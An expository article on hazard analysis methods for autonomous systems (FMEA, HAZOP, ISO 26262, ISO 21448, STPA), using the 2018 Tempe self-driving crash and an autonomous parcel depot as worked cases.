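# Capability-based hazard analysis for autonomous systems

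## Hazard analysis, autonomous systems and capabilities

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out, before a system goes into use, how it could hurt someone. They search for dangerous situations and their possible causes, then use the results to write requirements for the design. Most established methods come from aircraft, weapons and chemical plants, where designers knew the parts and functions in advance and a trained person was usually in charge.

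Capability-based hazard analysis is a loose name for attempts to analyse hazards by starting from what a system can do, such as detect a person or pick up a parcel, before anyone decides which sensor or algorithm will do it. These attempts mostly concern autonomous systems, meaning robots, vehicles and software that make decisions without direct human control.

### The basic terms, on a garage door

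A motorised garage door can illustrate the basic terms. An accident is an unintended event that leads to harm, such as the closing door pinning a child. A hazard is a state or situation that can lead to harm, such as the door moving down with someone under it. The *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, defines a hazard more strictly, as a condition that can turn into an accident "through a sequence of normal events and actions". Here "normal" means that nothing further has to break for the accident to happen.

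A cause is whatever produces the hazard. The door's sensor may be dead, someone may have mounted it too high to detect a crawling toddler, or a neighbour may press the remote control without looking. Only the dead sensor is a breakdown. The same glossary defines risk as severity multiplied by probability, and a safety requirement as a description of a property or behaviour that safety depends on.

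Under the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018), an opener must be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds, and must reopen the door if it has not closed completely within 30 seconds. The opener also needs a connection for an external device that detects people in the doorway. Most products use an electric eye, but the rule also allows a sensor on the door's edge, or any other device that gives equivalent protection. The rule therefore specifies what the device must achieve and leaves the choice of device open. This general requirement did not remove the need for device-specific work, and the rule still contains detailed tests that apply only to edge sensors, with different procedures for different types of door.

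The meaning of "hazard" varies slightly between methods. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that in STPA, a method that models who controls what, a hazard is a system state that leads to loss when combined with worst-case surroundings. By that definition, a door that closes with its obstacle detection switched off is hazardous even in an empty garage.

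### Four established methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing the system's components, then writes down each way a component can fail and traces the effects on the rest of the system. For example, if the electric eye's output sticks at "clear", the motor gets no signal to stop and the door comes down on whoever is there. Reliability engineers developed FMEA in the late 1950s for military equipment.

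Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event, such as "door closes on a person". The analyst places this event at the top of the tree and works out which combinations of lower events could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. With a person in the doorway, the door's sensor must miss them AND the reversing mechanism must fail. If each fails independently once in a thousand closings, both fail together once in a million. A power fault that affects both would invalidate this calculation because the failures would no longer be independent, so analysts look hard for common causes.

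Functional hazard assessment, a standard method in civil aviation, examines a system function by function, so an analyst can do it before anyone has chosen parts. For a garage door's function "reverse when something is in the way", the analyst considers what happens if the function is lost, operates wrongly, or operates when it isn't needed, and grades each outcome by severity. Losing the function can kill a child, while reversing unnecessarily leaves the garage open.

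A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise from the process industries. The team divides the design into sections and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" to what flows through each one (liquid in a pipe or, in this case, the signal from the eye to the motor). The team then looks for the causes and consequences of every deviation that makes sense, such as no signal, a late signal or a signal when nobody is there. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* accepts HAZOP for robotic and autonomous systems but cautions that analysts may need extra guidance and guidewords.

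Two of these methods already depend fairly little on the technology used. A functional hazard assessment of the door is much the same for an electric eye as for an edge sensor, and so is a HAZOP of a "person present" signal. Anyone who proposes capabilities as a new starting point therefore has to explain what they add to functions. By contrast, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), FMEA and fault trees focus mainly on component-level failures, which makes them less suited to finding unsafe interactions between people and software.

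### Autonomous systems

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, define autonomous systems as those with the capability to take decisions free from direct human control. Their guidance helps developers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

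Few engineers would call an automatic garage door autonomous, even though it reacts without human help. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) illustrates the distinction with a robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic cleaner follows the same path every time, and an adaptive one spends longer where the floor is dirtiest. An autonomous cleaner could also choose not to clean because someone in the house is asleep. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy classes a kettle that switches itself off as automatic, and reserves "autonomy" for systems that face open environments, a very large range of options and real uncertainty about the situation.

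There is no sharp boundary around what counts as autonomous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) quotes a definition that requires only actions "with little or no human supervision", which a thermostat would arguably satisfy. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) counts London's Docklands Light Railway as autonomous, though signals govern its traffic and barriers keep people off the tracks. It argues that the harder cases are systems whose surroundings are complex or only partly observable, and whose objectives are not fully specified. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the way. An autonomous car has to do this itself, and a functional hazard assessment can miss the functions involved because it only examines those that somebody has listed.

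To describe such a system McDermid and colleagues use a cycle of four steps, the sense-understand-decide-act model:

1. **Sense.** Sensors measure properties of the surroundings. A barometer, for instance, gives air pressure.
2. **Understand.** Software derives something more abstract from the measurements, such as altitude from pressure. Measured and derived properties together form the world model.
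3. **Decide.** The system selects a course of action that serves its purpose.
4. **Act.** It moves, grips, signals or transmits. The action changes the surroundings, and the cycle starts again.

Some of this machinery can be outside the system. The University of York's *Implementation of a RAS to provide the required behaviour* (RAS stands for robotic and autonomous system) gives the example of a car that receives information from roadside beacons.

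The line between understanding and deciding is easy to misplace. Hawkins and colleagues class detecting an object as understanding, and choosing whether to slow down or steer around it as deciding. The distinction matters for safety because the deciding part has only the world model to go on, and so must treat it as true, as *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) points out. A system that plans faultlessly from a wrong world model can therefore still run someone over. What the system takes to be true, as opposed to what is true, is called its belief state.

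All of this holds only under the conditions that engineers specify in an operational domain model. For cars, the usual term is operational design domain (ODD). *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) follows the motor industry standard SAE J3016, in which the ODD covers environmental, geographical, traffic and road characteristics. McDermid and colleagues chose the more general name "operational domain model" to cover systems other than vehicles. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an ODD for AI-based systems in general.

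It is difficult to decide how much detail the model needs. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of an office robot, "wall" or "door" is too coarse an entry because some sensors cannot detect translucent material. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, is one of them. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, children and adults need separate entries instead of a single entry for "people". But even ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations, which is too many to analyse one by one.

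A system can fail even when it stays inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, so its developers make no claim about detecting it. But the detector may also miss a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because the training data held too few examples.

### What "capability" means

Authors use "capability" differently across fields, and sometimes within one. Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues (2022), in *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing*, complain that factory engineers use "capability", "skill" and "task" without clearly separating them. They define a capability as an "implementation-independent specification of a function", such as drilling a hole of a given depth and diameter in certain materials, and a skill as an executable implementation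 of a capability. Many skills can implement the same capability. *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (2022) applies the idea to robots, with "transport" as a capability that takes an object and a destination. Both papers define capabilities in order to compare and combine machines, and neither definition came from safety work.

In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) call a coordinated sequence of behaviours a capability. Their list includes localization, object detection, motion planning and manipulation. They also require a performance threshold. They define reliability as the permitted variance of the error divided by the measured variance, and set it to zero if the measured variance exceeds the permitted one. A car that must hold its lane to within 4% of the lane's width must meet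 a stricter threshold than one allowed 20%, and they consider the lane-tracking technology irrelevant to whether it does. They use "hazard" unusually broadly, counting the execution of any required capability as one.

Vehicle engineers often draw capabilities as nodes in a dependency graph, where "keep in lane" depends on "perceive lane markings" and "steer". In AI safety, a capability is usually something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and people often discover it by testing the finished model. Factory planners specify capabilities in advance, so an analysis can begin early but will cover only what somebody specified. An analysis of discovered abilities can include ones nobody intended, but it has to wait until there is something to test.

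In all these uses, a capability is roughly something a system can do, stated without naming the parts or software behind it. An office delivery robot illustrates how a capability differs from related concepts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A part of the system | The lidar unit at the front |
| Function | What designers specified the system or a part to do | Send obstacle positions to the planner |
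| Capability | Something the system can do, by whatever means | Detect a person in its path |
| Behaviour | What the system observably does | It slows, then stops short of a visitor |
| Task | What somebody wants done | Take this parcel to the second floor |

Function is the hardest concept to distinguish from capability. Designers assign a function, but a system has a capability whether or not anyone assigned it. A robot strong enough to push a fire door open has that capability even if nobody designed it to open doors. Hawkins and colleagues use a narrower term, "autonomous capabilities", for what a system does on its own or with responsibility shared with a human. Their delivery robot needs a person to load and unload packages.

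### Starting from capabilities

A single method of hazard analysis might start from capabilities, so that its results still apply when the sensor, algorithm or industry changes. The idea is somewhat plausible on the surface. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares five case studies, from space debris removal to nuclear inspection, and describes their main hazards largely by what the machines do wrong, such as failing to grasp an object, navigating unsafely or misidentifying a fire. The comparison summarises concerns and does not test a method, but hardly any of its entries name a part.

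An engineer who analyses the capability "detect a person in the path" by starting from the lidar unit fills in an FMEA worksheet with faults such as lost laser power, a dirty window or a loose connector. Each fault removes some or all of the distance readings. The worksheet is useful to whoever buys and maintains the unit, but it has no natural row for the case where the lidar works correctly and the software mistakes a person for a coat stand, because no part of the lidar has failed. If the company switches to cameras, most of the rows no longer apply.

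An engineer who starts from the capability applies guidewords to the detection itself. If detection is omitted, the robot drives on into the person. If it comes late, the robot brakes too late. If the system reports a person where nobody stands, the robot stops for no reason, which may block a corridor or, on a road, invite a collision from behind. The coat stand now has a place, under "omitted". From the "late" row comes a requirement: the robot must detect the person at a distance of at least

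$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay between the person coming into range and the brakes biting, and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, that comes to about 1.9 metres.

The formula does not depend on a particular sensor, so its form stays the same after a switch from lidar to cameras or from one detection algorithm to another, but the calculated distance may change. If the new software needs a full second, the distance grows to about 2.6 metres.

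The results carry over less well when the industry changes. McDermid and colleagues note that the same humanoid robot could work in a factory or a retirement home, with different hazards and safeguards in each. The list of deviations (omitted, late, false) would probably still apply, but the severities and acceptable failure rates would not. The capability analysis also cannot show that "omitted" is likely when a person stands behind a translucent door, because predicting that requires knowing that the robot uses a lidar.

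## The Tempe crash and the limits of failure-based analysis

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The crash is therefore a hard case for any hazard analysis method that starts from what might break.

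### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, lidar and cameras. Its software then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. The prediction relied on the object's past positions and on a "goal" typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions.

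The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk, while the car drove in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
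| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software calculated that the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

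About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and took hold of the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

It is tempting to put most of the blame on the suppressed braking, but the numbers don't really support this. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, and had also capped how quickly it could build up, at 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the car had. Braking from the 1.2-second mark within these limits would have reduced its speed by about

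$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second}$$

or 8 mph, for an impact at roughly 35 mph. At 3.9 seconds, however, the car was still 74 metres away and needed only about 42 metres to stop within the same limits. A correct path prediction at that point would have left plenty of room.

The braking limits also mattered. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could brake harder than Uber's system, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

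### What established methods would have listed

Nobody can rerun Uber's hazard analysis fairly with hindsight, but an analyst can work out which entries each method would naturally have produced. Besides FMEA and HAZOP, the obvious method to consider is the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. The analyst takes a vehicle function, supposes that the electronics behind it malfunction, and combines the malfunction with a driving situation to get a "hazardous event".

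An FMEA would have listed a dead radar, a dirty lidar window and a loose cable. A HAZOP of "detect objects" would have identified "no detection" and "late detection", and an ISO 26262 analysis would have included the loss of detection. None of these failures occurred in the Tempe crash, and the radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away.

An FMEA can treat the classifier as a component with the failure mode "wrong class", but this single row would cover a great many cases without showing when to expect them. The HAZOP guideword "intermittent" is more useful because it suggests a class that keeps changing, as happened in Tempe. Even so, a HAZOP team would have seen the danger only if someone on the team knew that each change made the system discard the object's past positions. ISO 26262 can also cover a wrong class, provided that the engineers regard it as a malfunction.

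The path prediction software followed its design, which did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. Nothing failed, so an FMEA has no obvious row for this problem, and an ISO 26262 analysis also has trouble with it. A HAZOP of "predict the path of road users" could reach "wrong path", but the team would still have to think of someone crossing in the middle of a block. That would not have been hard, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers and that their training covered jaywalking.

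The NTSB gives the lack of a crosswalk as a reason the software both predicted the wrong path and failed to recognise a pedestrian. The lack of a crosswalk clearly explains the first error, but it's less clear why it should have caused the second.

HAZOP does best at the braking step. Applying the guideword "late" to "brake in an emergency" directly identifies the case of a car that brakes one second late and travels about 19 metres in that second. An FMEA would more naturally list a brake command lost through a fault, but here the software withheld the command by design. An ISO 26262 analysis could list late braking, but how seriously the engineers took it would depend on what they assumed about the operator.

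A HAZOP would have covered "operator does not take over" if the team had counted taking over as a function. A component FMEA normally has no row for a person. Under ISO 26262, engineers consider people when they rate an event, by estimating whether somebody could still prevent the harm.

A function-level HAZOP does rather well on this case. The crash is also poor evidence that careful analysts tried the established methods and failed, because Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and the company's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. However, the crash does show the kind of hazard that an analyst can easily miss by asking only about failures.

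### Why autonomous systems are harder to analyse

People can be harmed even when no part breaks, which is the most obvious difficulty with failure-based analysis. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a NASA Ames Research Center gap analysis by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, calls for hazard assessment of more autonomous aircraft to cover disturbances and interactions that cause trouble "when no failures are present". Cars with no human operator have the same problem. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles because the cars could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. The remedy was new software, since the problem was how the cars behaved around these barriers.

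Learned functions make failure-based analysis even harder because nobody can write a full specification for them. An engineer can say what a relay should do and list the ways it might fail. The requirement to "recognise a pedestrian" is about people, but the software works on pixels, and there is no agreed way to translate one into the other. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a week-long seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. According to the report, engineers have validated fault models for conventional hardware and software, because hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones, but they have no comparable theory for learned models and so no sound basis for deciding what to test and control.

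The Tempe crash illustrates this only in part. The changing classifications look like a perception problem of this kind, but the rules that discarded past positions and left out jaywalking were ordinary design decisions that someone could have found by reading the design.

There are also too many operating situations to list. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, the University of York's guidance for cars, Hawkins notes that ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies for vehicle-level hazard analysis. He writes that none of them has proved particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because of the number and variety of situations. He describes deciding how finely to divide these situations as an open challenge. A coarse list could easily miss a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

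Aviation shows most clearly what happens when the human operator is removed. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to deal with severe weather, and if the pilot fails, the industry attributes this to human error and looks at pilot training. The aircraft's designers never had to write down everything a competent pilot would notice. As Mbaye and colleagues point out, a more autonomous aircraft may have to handle the weather itself, so its design has to provide for that task and the hazard analysis has to cover it.

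Keeping a human as a backup doesn't necessarily solve this. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. But research reviewed by the NTSB consistently shows that people are very bad at monitoring automation and detect its failures less often when failures are rare, so a more reliable driving system can make its operator a worse backup. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, so there was no second operator to notice that the driver was watching television.

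### Ratings that presume a driver

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening ones. Exposure runs from E1 to E4, depending on how often the vehicle is in the situation concerned. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not. (Each scale also has a zero class, for events that need no further rating.)

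The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which governs how rigorous the development has to be. The standard sets the level with a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets "QM", for quality management, meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough.

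The event "car does not brake for a pedestrian at 45 mph" has severity S3 and, for this example, an assumed exposure of E3. If engineers assume an alert operator who can easily intervene, they choose C1, which gives ASIL A. If they assume an operator who may be looking at a phone, they choose C3, which gives ASIL C. The ratings differ only because of the assumption about the operator.

Controllability covers everyone involved, including a pedestrian who jumps aside, but the rating depends mostly on the driver. When a car has no driver, engineers can rate every hazard C3. This is cautious, but controllability then no longer helps them tell urgent hazards from less urgent ones.

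The other two ratings, severity and exposure, also become less stable. Severity can depend on where a failure happens. Mbaye and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft on a disaster-response mission, whose loss would be much worse over a city than over open country. To rate exposure, engineers need to know which situation they are counting. They can fairly easily estimate how often a car meets pedestrians, but it is harder to estimate how often it meets pedestrians its classifier will misclassify, because nobody knows in advance which pedestrians those will be.

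### ISO 21448 and the intended function

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a malfunction. It was published in full in 2022 and deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers two kinds of insufficiency: a specification that is inadequate for the conditions the vehicle meets, and a system that doesn't perform well enough to satisfy its specification. The analyst looks for "triggering conditions", the features of a situation that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

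The Tempe crash fits this vocabulary well. The path predictor did not account for jaywalking, which was an insufficient specification, and the changing classifications were insufficient performance. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The operator stopped watching the road, which is a highly foreseeable form of misuse.

Uber's repairs after the crash were of the same type. Its engineers made the software account for midblock crossings, made it keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and removed action suppression. When Uber simulated the crash with the revised software, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

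ISO 21448 divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless, with the aim of shrinking the share that is both unknown and hazardous. It leaves analysts the most work in identifying triggering conditions, and they can't be sure their list is complete. Analysts use other methods to help with the search, and Mbaye and colleagues note that STPA, which models who controls what, is making its way into the standard.

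ISO 21448 also leaves it unclear when to stop the analysis. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for judging the safety of machine learning, and Troubitsyna and colleagues add that it gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable. The standard therefore gives engineers a proper place to record what went wrong in Tempe, but much less help in finding the next case before it happens.

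### A depot where the standard procedure worked

ISO 26262 can still be useful when there is no driver. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies the standard's hazard analysis to a parcel depot where vans drive themselves between washing, charging and loading stations. Sensors around the depot track vehicles and people, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. The vans also have their own obstacle detection and emergency braking.

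The analysts applied four guidewords to the functional requirements: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. They identified eight hazardous events, all ending in a collision with a pedestrian. The causes include lost brakes, unintended acceleration, delayed messages from the central computer and a failed emergency stop. From these events they derived six safety goals, such as limiting each van's speed and keeping an emergency stop available at all times.

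The paper then rates the goals for different conditions. At under 10 mph, with people kept out of the driving area, five of the six goals needed only ordinary quality management, and the sixth, the speed limit, needed ASIL A. At 10 to 25 mph, with people free to walk about, three goals rose to ASIL C. The paper therefore recommends that operators start with slow vans in restricted areas and expand later.

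The depot setting made hazards much easier to control. The depot has a fence, an expected top speed of 15 mph and a short list of participants, and the central computer has a record of every active vehicle. Management can keep pedestrians out, which is not an option on a public road. Stopping is also usually safe in a yard, so it can serve as the response to many different problems. Troubitsyna and colleagues make a similar point about factories, where simple safety functions without AI can limit the risk from learned components, but they doubt that such solutions would transfer easily to open environments.

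The analysis also states as a requirement that the depot's sensors "shall detect all vehicles and pedestrians" at all times, which leaves the hardest question, whether they can, unexamined. Most of the eight causes are then losses or delays of something that otherwise works. Only "faulty prediction" much resembles the Tempe crash, and its single row doesn't indicate which pedestrians the system might get wrong.

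The analysis also has problems in its details. A van must stop if it loses contact with the central computer for more than three seconds, because the paper says a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its sensors. It actually covers about 20 metres. With no driver to control the van, Pandey and colleagues count on automatic emergency braking for some controllability, and so rate the goals for on-board obstacle detection and braking at only ASIL B in the most dangerous conditions. But emergency braking only starts on a signal from the obstacle detection and needs working brakes, so it can hardly make up for the loss of either.

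The depot paper shows that the standard procedure can produce a short, usable set of requirements for a closed site. It does not establish whether the eight events are complete, since component-level FMEA and hardware validation are still future work.

### Who says that a method is missing

Published complaints about hazard analysis for autonomous systems are narrow in scope. Hawkins writes only about cars. He considers FMEA and the other techniques suggested in ISO 26262 ineffective for autonomous driving, though he gives no data, and he doesn't include HAZOP in this criticism. He names HAZOP and STPA as the two methods that practitioners most commonly adopt. His complaint about HAZOP is that it lacks guidance on how to adapt its guidewords to autonomous driving and how to account for the situations a vehicle may meet, which better documentation might provide.

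The NASA paper is about functional hazard assessment in civil aviation. Mbaye and colleagues accept that the existing process is adequate for conventional aircraft, but they are concerned that new types, such as air taxis and firefighting drones, may have too many possible hazards for any team of experts to identify in full. They propose extending the process with data from past incidents, simulation and formal models of functions, while keeping experts in charge.

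The paper also argues that the aviation guidelines specify which columns to put in the table but give analysts very little help identifying the functions, so different experts often come up with different lists. Identifying functions is harder for a drone that looks for wildfires on one flight and carries supplies on the next, because its functions change with its role. Starting from capabilities might help if analysts could agree on them more easily than on functions, but the paper doesn't test this.

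The Dagstuhl report has the widest scope, with participants from aviation, the car industry and machine learning, but it records seminar discussions rather than experiments. Its main criticism concerns assurance, meaning how anyone could justify confidence in a learned component, and hazard analysis is only part of that. Troubitsyna and colleagues also report the view that using AI for individual components should not radically change safety engineering, because safety belongs to the whole system. The participants mostly wanted engineers to apply existing processes more rigorously and to add new methods for gaps specific to the technology. The request for new methods counts against using a method that stays the same whatever the technology.

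## STPA and the claim that a general method already exists

Supporters of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can reasonably say that a general method already exists. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, devised STPA to find hazards that arise even when every part works as intended. Analysts can start it before anyone has chosen a sensor or an algorithm, and they have applied it to systems as different as train doors and fertilizer plants. If it works as well as its supporters claim, capability-based hazard analysis may be mostly the same method under a new name.

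### Safety as a control problem

FMEA and fault trees explain an accident as the result of one or more failures. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that failures explain only some accidents and that engineers should treat safety as a control problem. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

Operators were restarting the Moerdijk plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. They did react, and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.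 An FMEA of the protection system would naturally list the ways it could fail to close the outlet, but in this accident the danger came from closing it as intended.

Leveson describes such a plant as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be software or a person, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", a set of assumptions about the process that is much the same as a belief state. The Moerdijk operators' process model left out the reaction, so they kept adding heat. Managers and regulators count as controllers too, so an analyst can examine a company's decisions in the same way as its software.

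John Thomas, who later wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, applies the argument to software in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012). He points out that software does not wear out. It usually contributes to an accident by correctly following instructions that were wrong from the start. Analysts often leave software out of fault trees or put it in a single box marked "software failure", which gives programmers almost nothing to work with.

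### The four steps on an emergency brake

Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, applied STPA to the automatic emergency brake of a car that has no driver to take over. The brake activates when normal braking has not kept the car far enough from an obstacle.

The first step is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Sharma and colleagues chose three losses: a collision with something that can move, a collision with something that can't, and an injury to passengers without a collision. Their hazards include getting closer than a minimum safe distance to a moving object ahead, and braking hard enough to hurt passengers.

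In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Here the emergency brake controller sends a braking command to the brakes, which slow the car. Sensors monitor the car and its surroundings, and a "state estimator" combines their readings into feedback for the controller.

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. The analyst asks of each command when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for the wrong length of time. For the emergency brake, most of the answers depend on the "collision imminent braking distance", at which the brake has to act. Sharma and colleagues say that this distance varies with speed and road conditions. For a stationary obstacle, a simple version is the delivery robot's formula, $vt + v^2/2a$, plus the minimum safe distance. At 20 metres per second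 (about 45 mph), with a delay of half a second, braking at 7 metres per second squared and a minimum safe distance of 2 metres, the braking distance is about 41 metres.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | No braking command although an obstacle is closer than 41 metres |
| Given in an unsafe way or situation | A command too weak to stop the car in time, or full braking on a clear road |
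| Given too early, too late or out of order | A command that comes one second after the car has passed the 41-metre mark |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes released while the car is still closing on the obstacle, or held on after it has gone |

Sharma and colleagues list both the missing command and the weak command, and their other entries follow the same pattern. The analyst turns each entry into a safety requirement by reversing it. For example, the missing command becomes the requirement that the system must give the braking command whenever the car is within the collision imminent braking distance.

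The situation in which the controller acts matters as much as the command. Thomas therefore writes an unsafe control action as a set of four items,

$$(S, T, CA, C)$$

where $S$ is the controller, $T$ records whether it gives or withholds the command, $CA$ is the command and $C$ is the context. His own example is a controller for train doors. If it does not open the doors at a platform on an ordinary day, passengers are annoyed but nobody is in danger. If it does not open them during an emergency, people can't get out.

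In the fourth step, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. To do this, the analyst checks what could be wrong at each point in the control loop. In one of Sharma and colleagues' scenarios, the software miscalculates an obstacle's path, so the controller gives no command because it predicts that the obstacle will stay clear of the car. The analyst also has to consider cases where the controller gives the right command but the brakes don't carry it out.

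The causes of the Tempe crash fit well into STPA's categories, although sorting known causes is much easier than finding them in advance. Uber's one-second delay belongs under "too late", and its cap on braking force could have made the command too weak. The bad path prediction was a flaw in the process model. The operator was a second controller who received no feedback about the delay.

### Changing the technology

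STPA depends fairly little on the specific technology used because the control structure describes what each element does. Sharma and colleagues' diagram contains "sensors" and a "state estimator" without specifying lidar, cameras or a particular algorithm. Switching from lidar to cameras therefore leaves the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions unchanged, even if the braking distance needs recalculating.

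Sharma and colleagues used this property when assessing an existing self-driving vehicle. They kept the vehicle's design out of the analysis to avoid bias, then compared the resulting requirements with the vehicle and used the gaps to revise its design. They believe other engineers could use the same analysis to check any emergency brake of this kind.

The method is also used in different industries. Leveson reports wide use in aviation, defence and car manufacturing, and less in chemical processing, where HAZOP is common. In 2025, researchers tried STPA on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

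The fourth step depends more on technology than the first three do. "The software misjudges the obstacle's path" is a general scenario, but to prevent it, engineers need to know why the software would misjudge the path. Sharma and colleagues' explanation includes a fault in image processing, which is possible only in a system that processes images.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to make the search for causes more systematic with a table. It lists four blocks (sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process) and four problems with the information at each, which can be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed. The possible reasons are spoofing (a deliberately faked signal), component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure. This gives up to 64 combinations, but every reason is a fault or an attack. A classifier that works normally and mistakes a pedestrian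 for something else has no obvious place in the table. STPA does not exclude this case, since their general diagram of the control loop includes an incorrect process model, but the table shows how easily an analyst using STPA can slip back into listing failures.

### Comparisons with other methods

In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with traditional methods, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios found with the other methods, and many more, while using fewer resources. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues note in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023) that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

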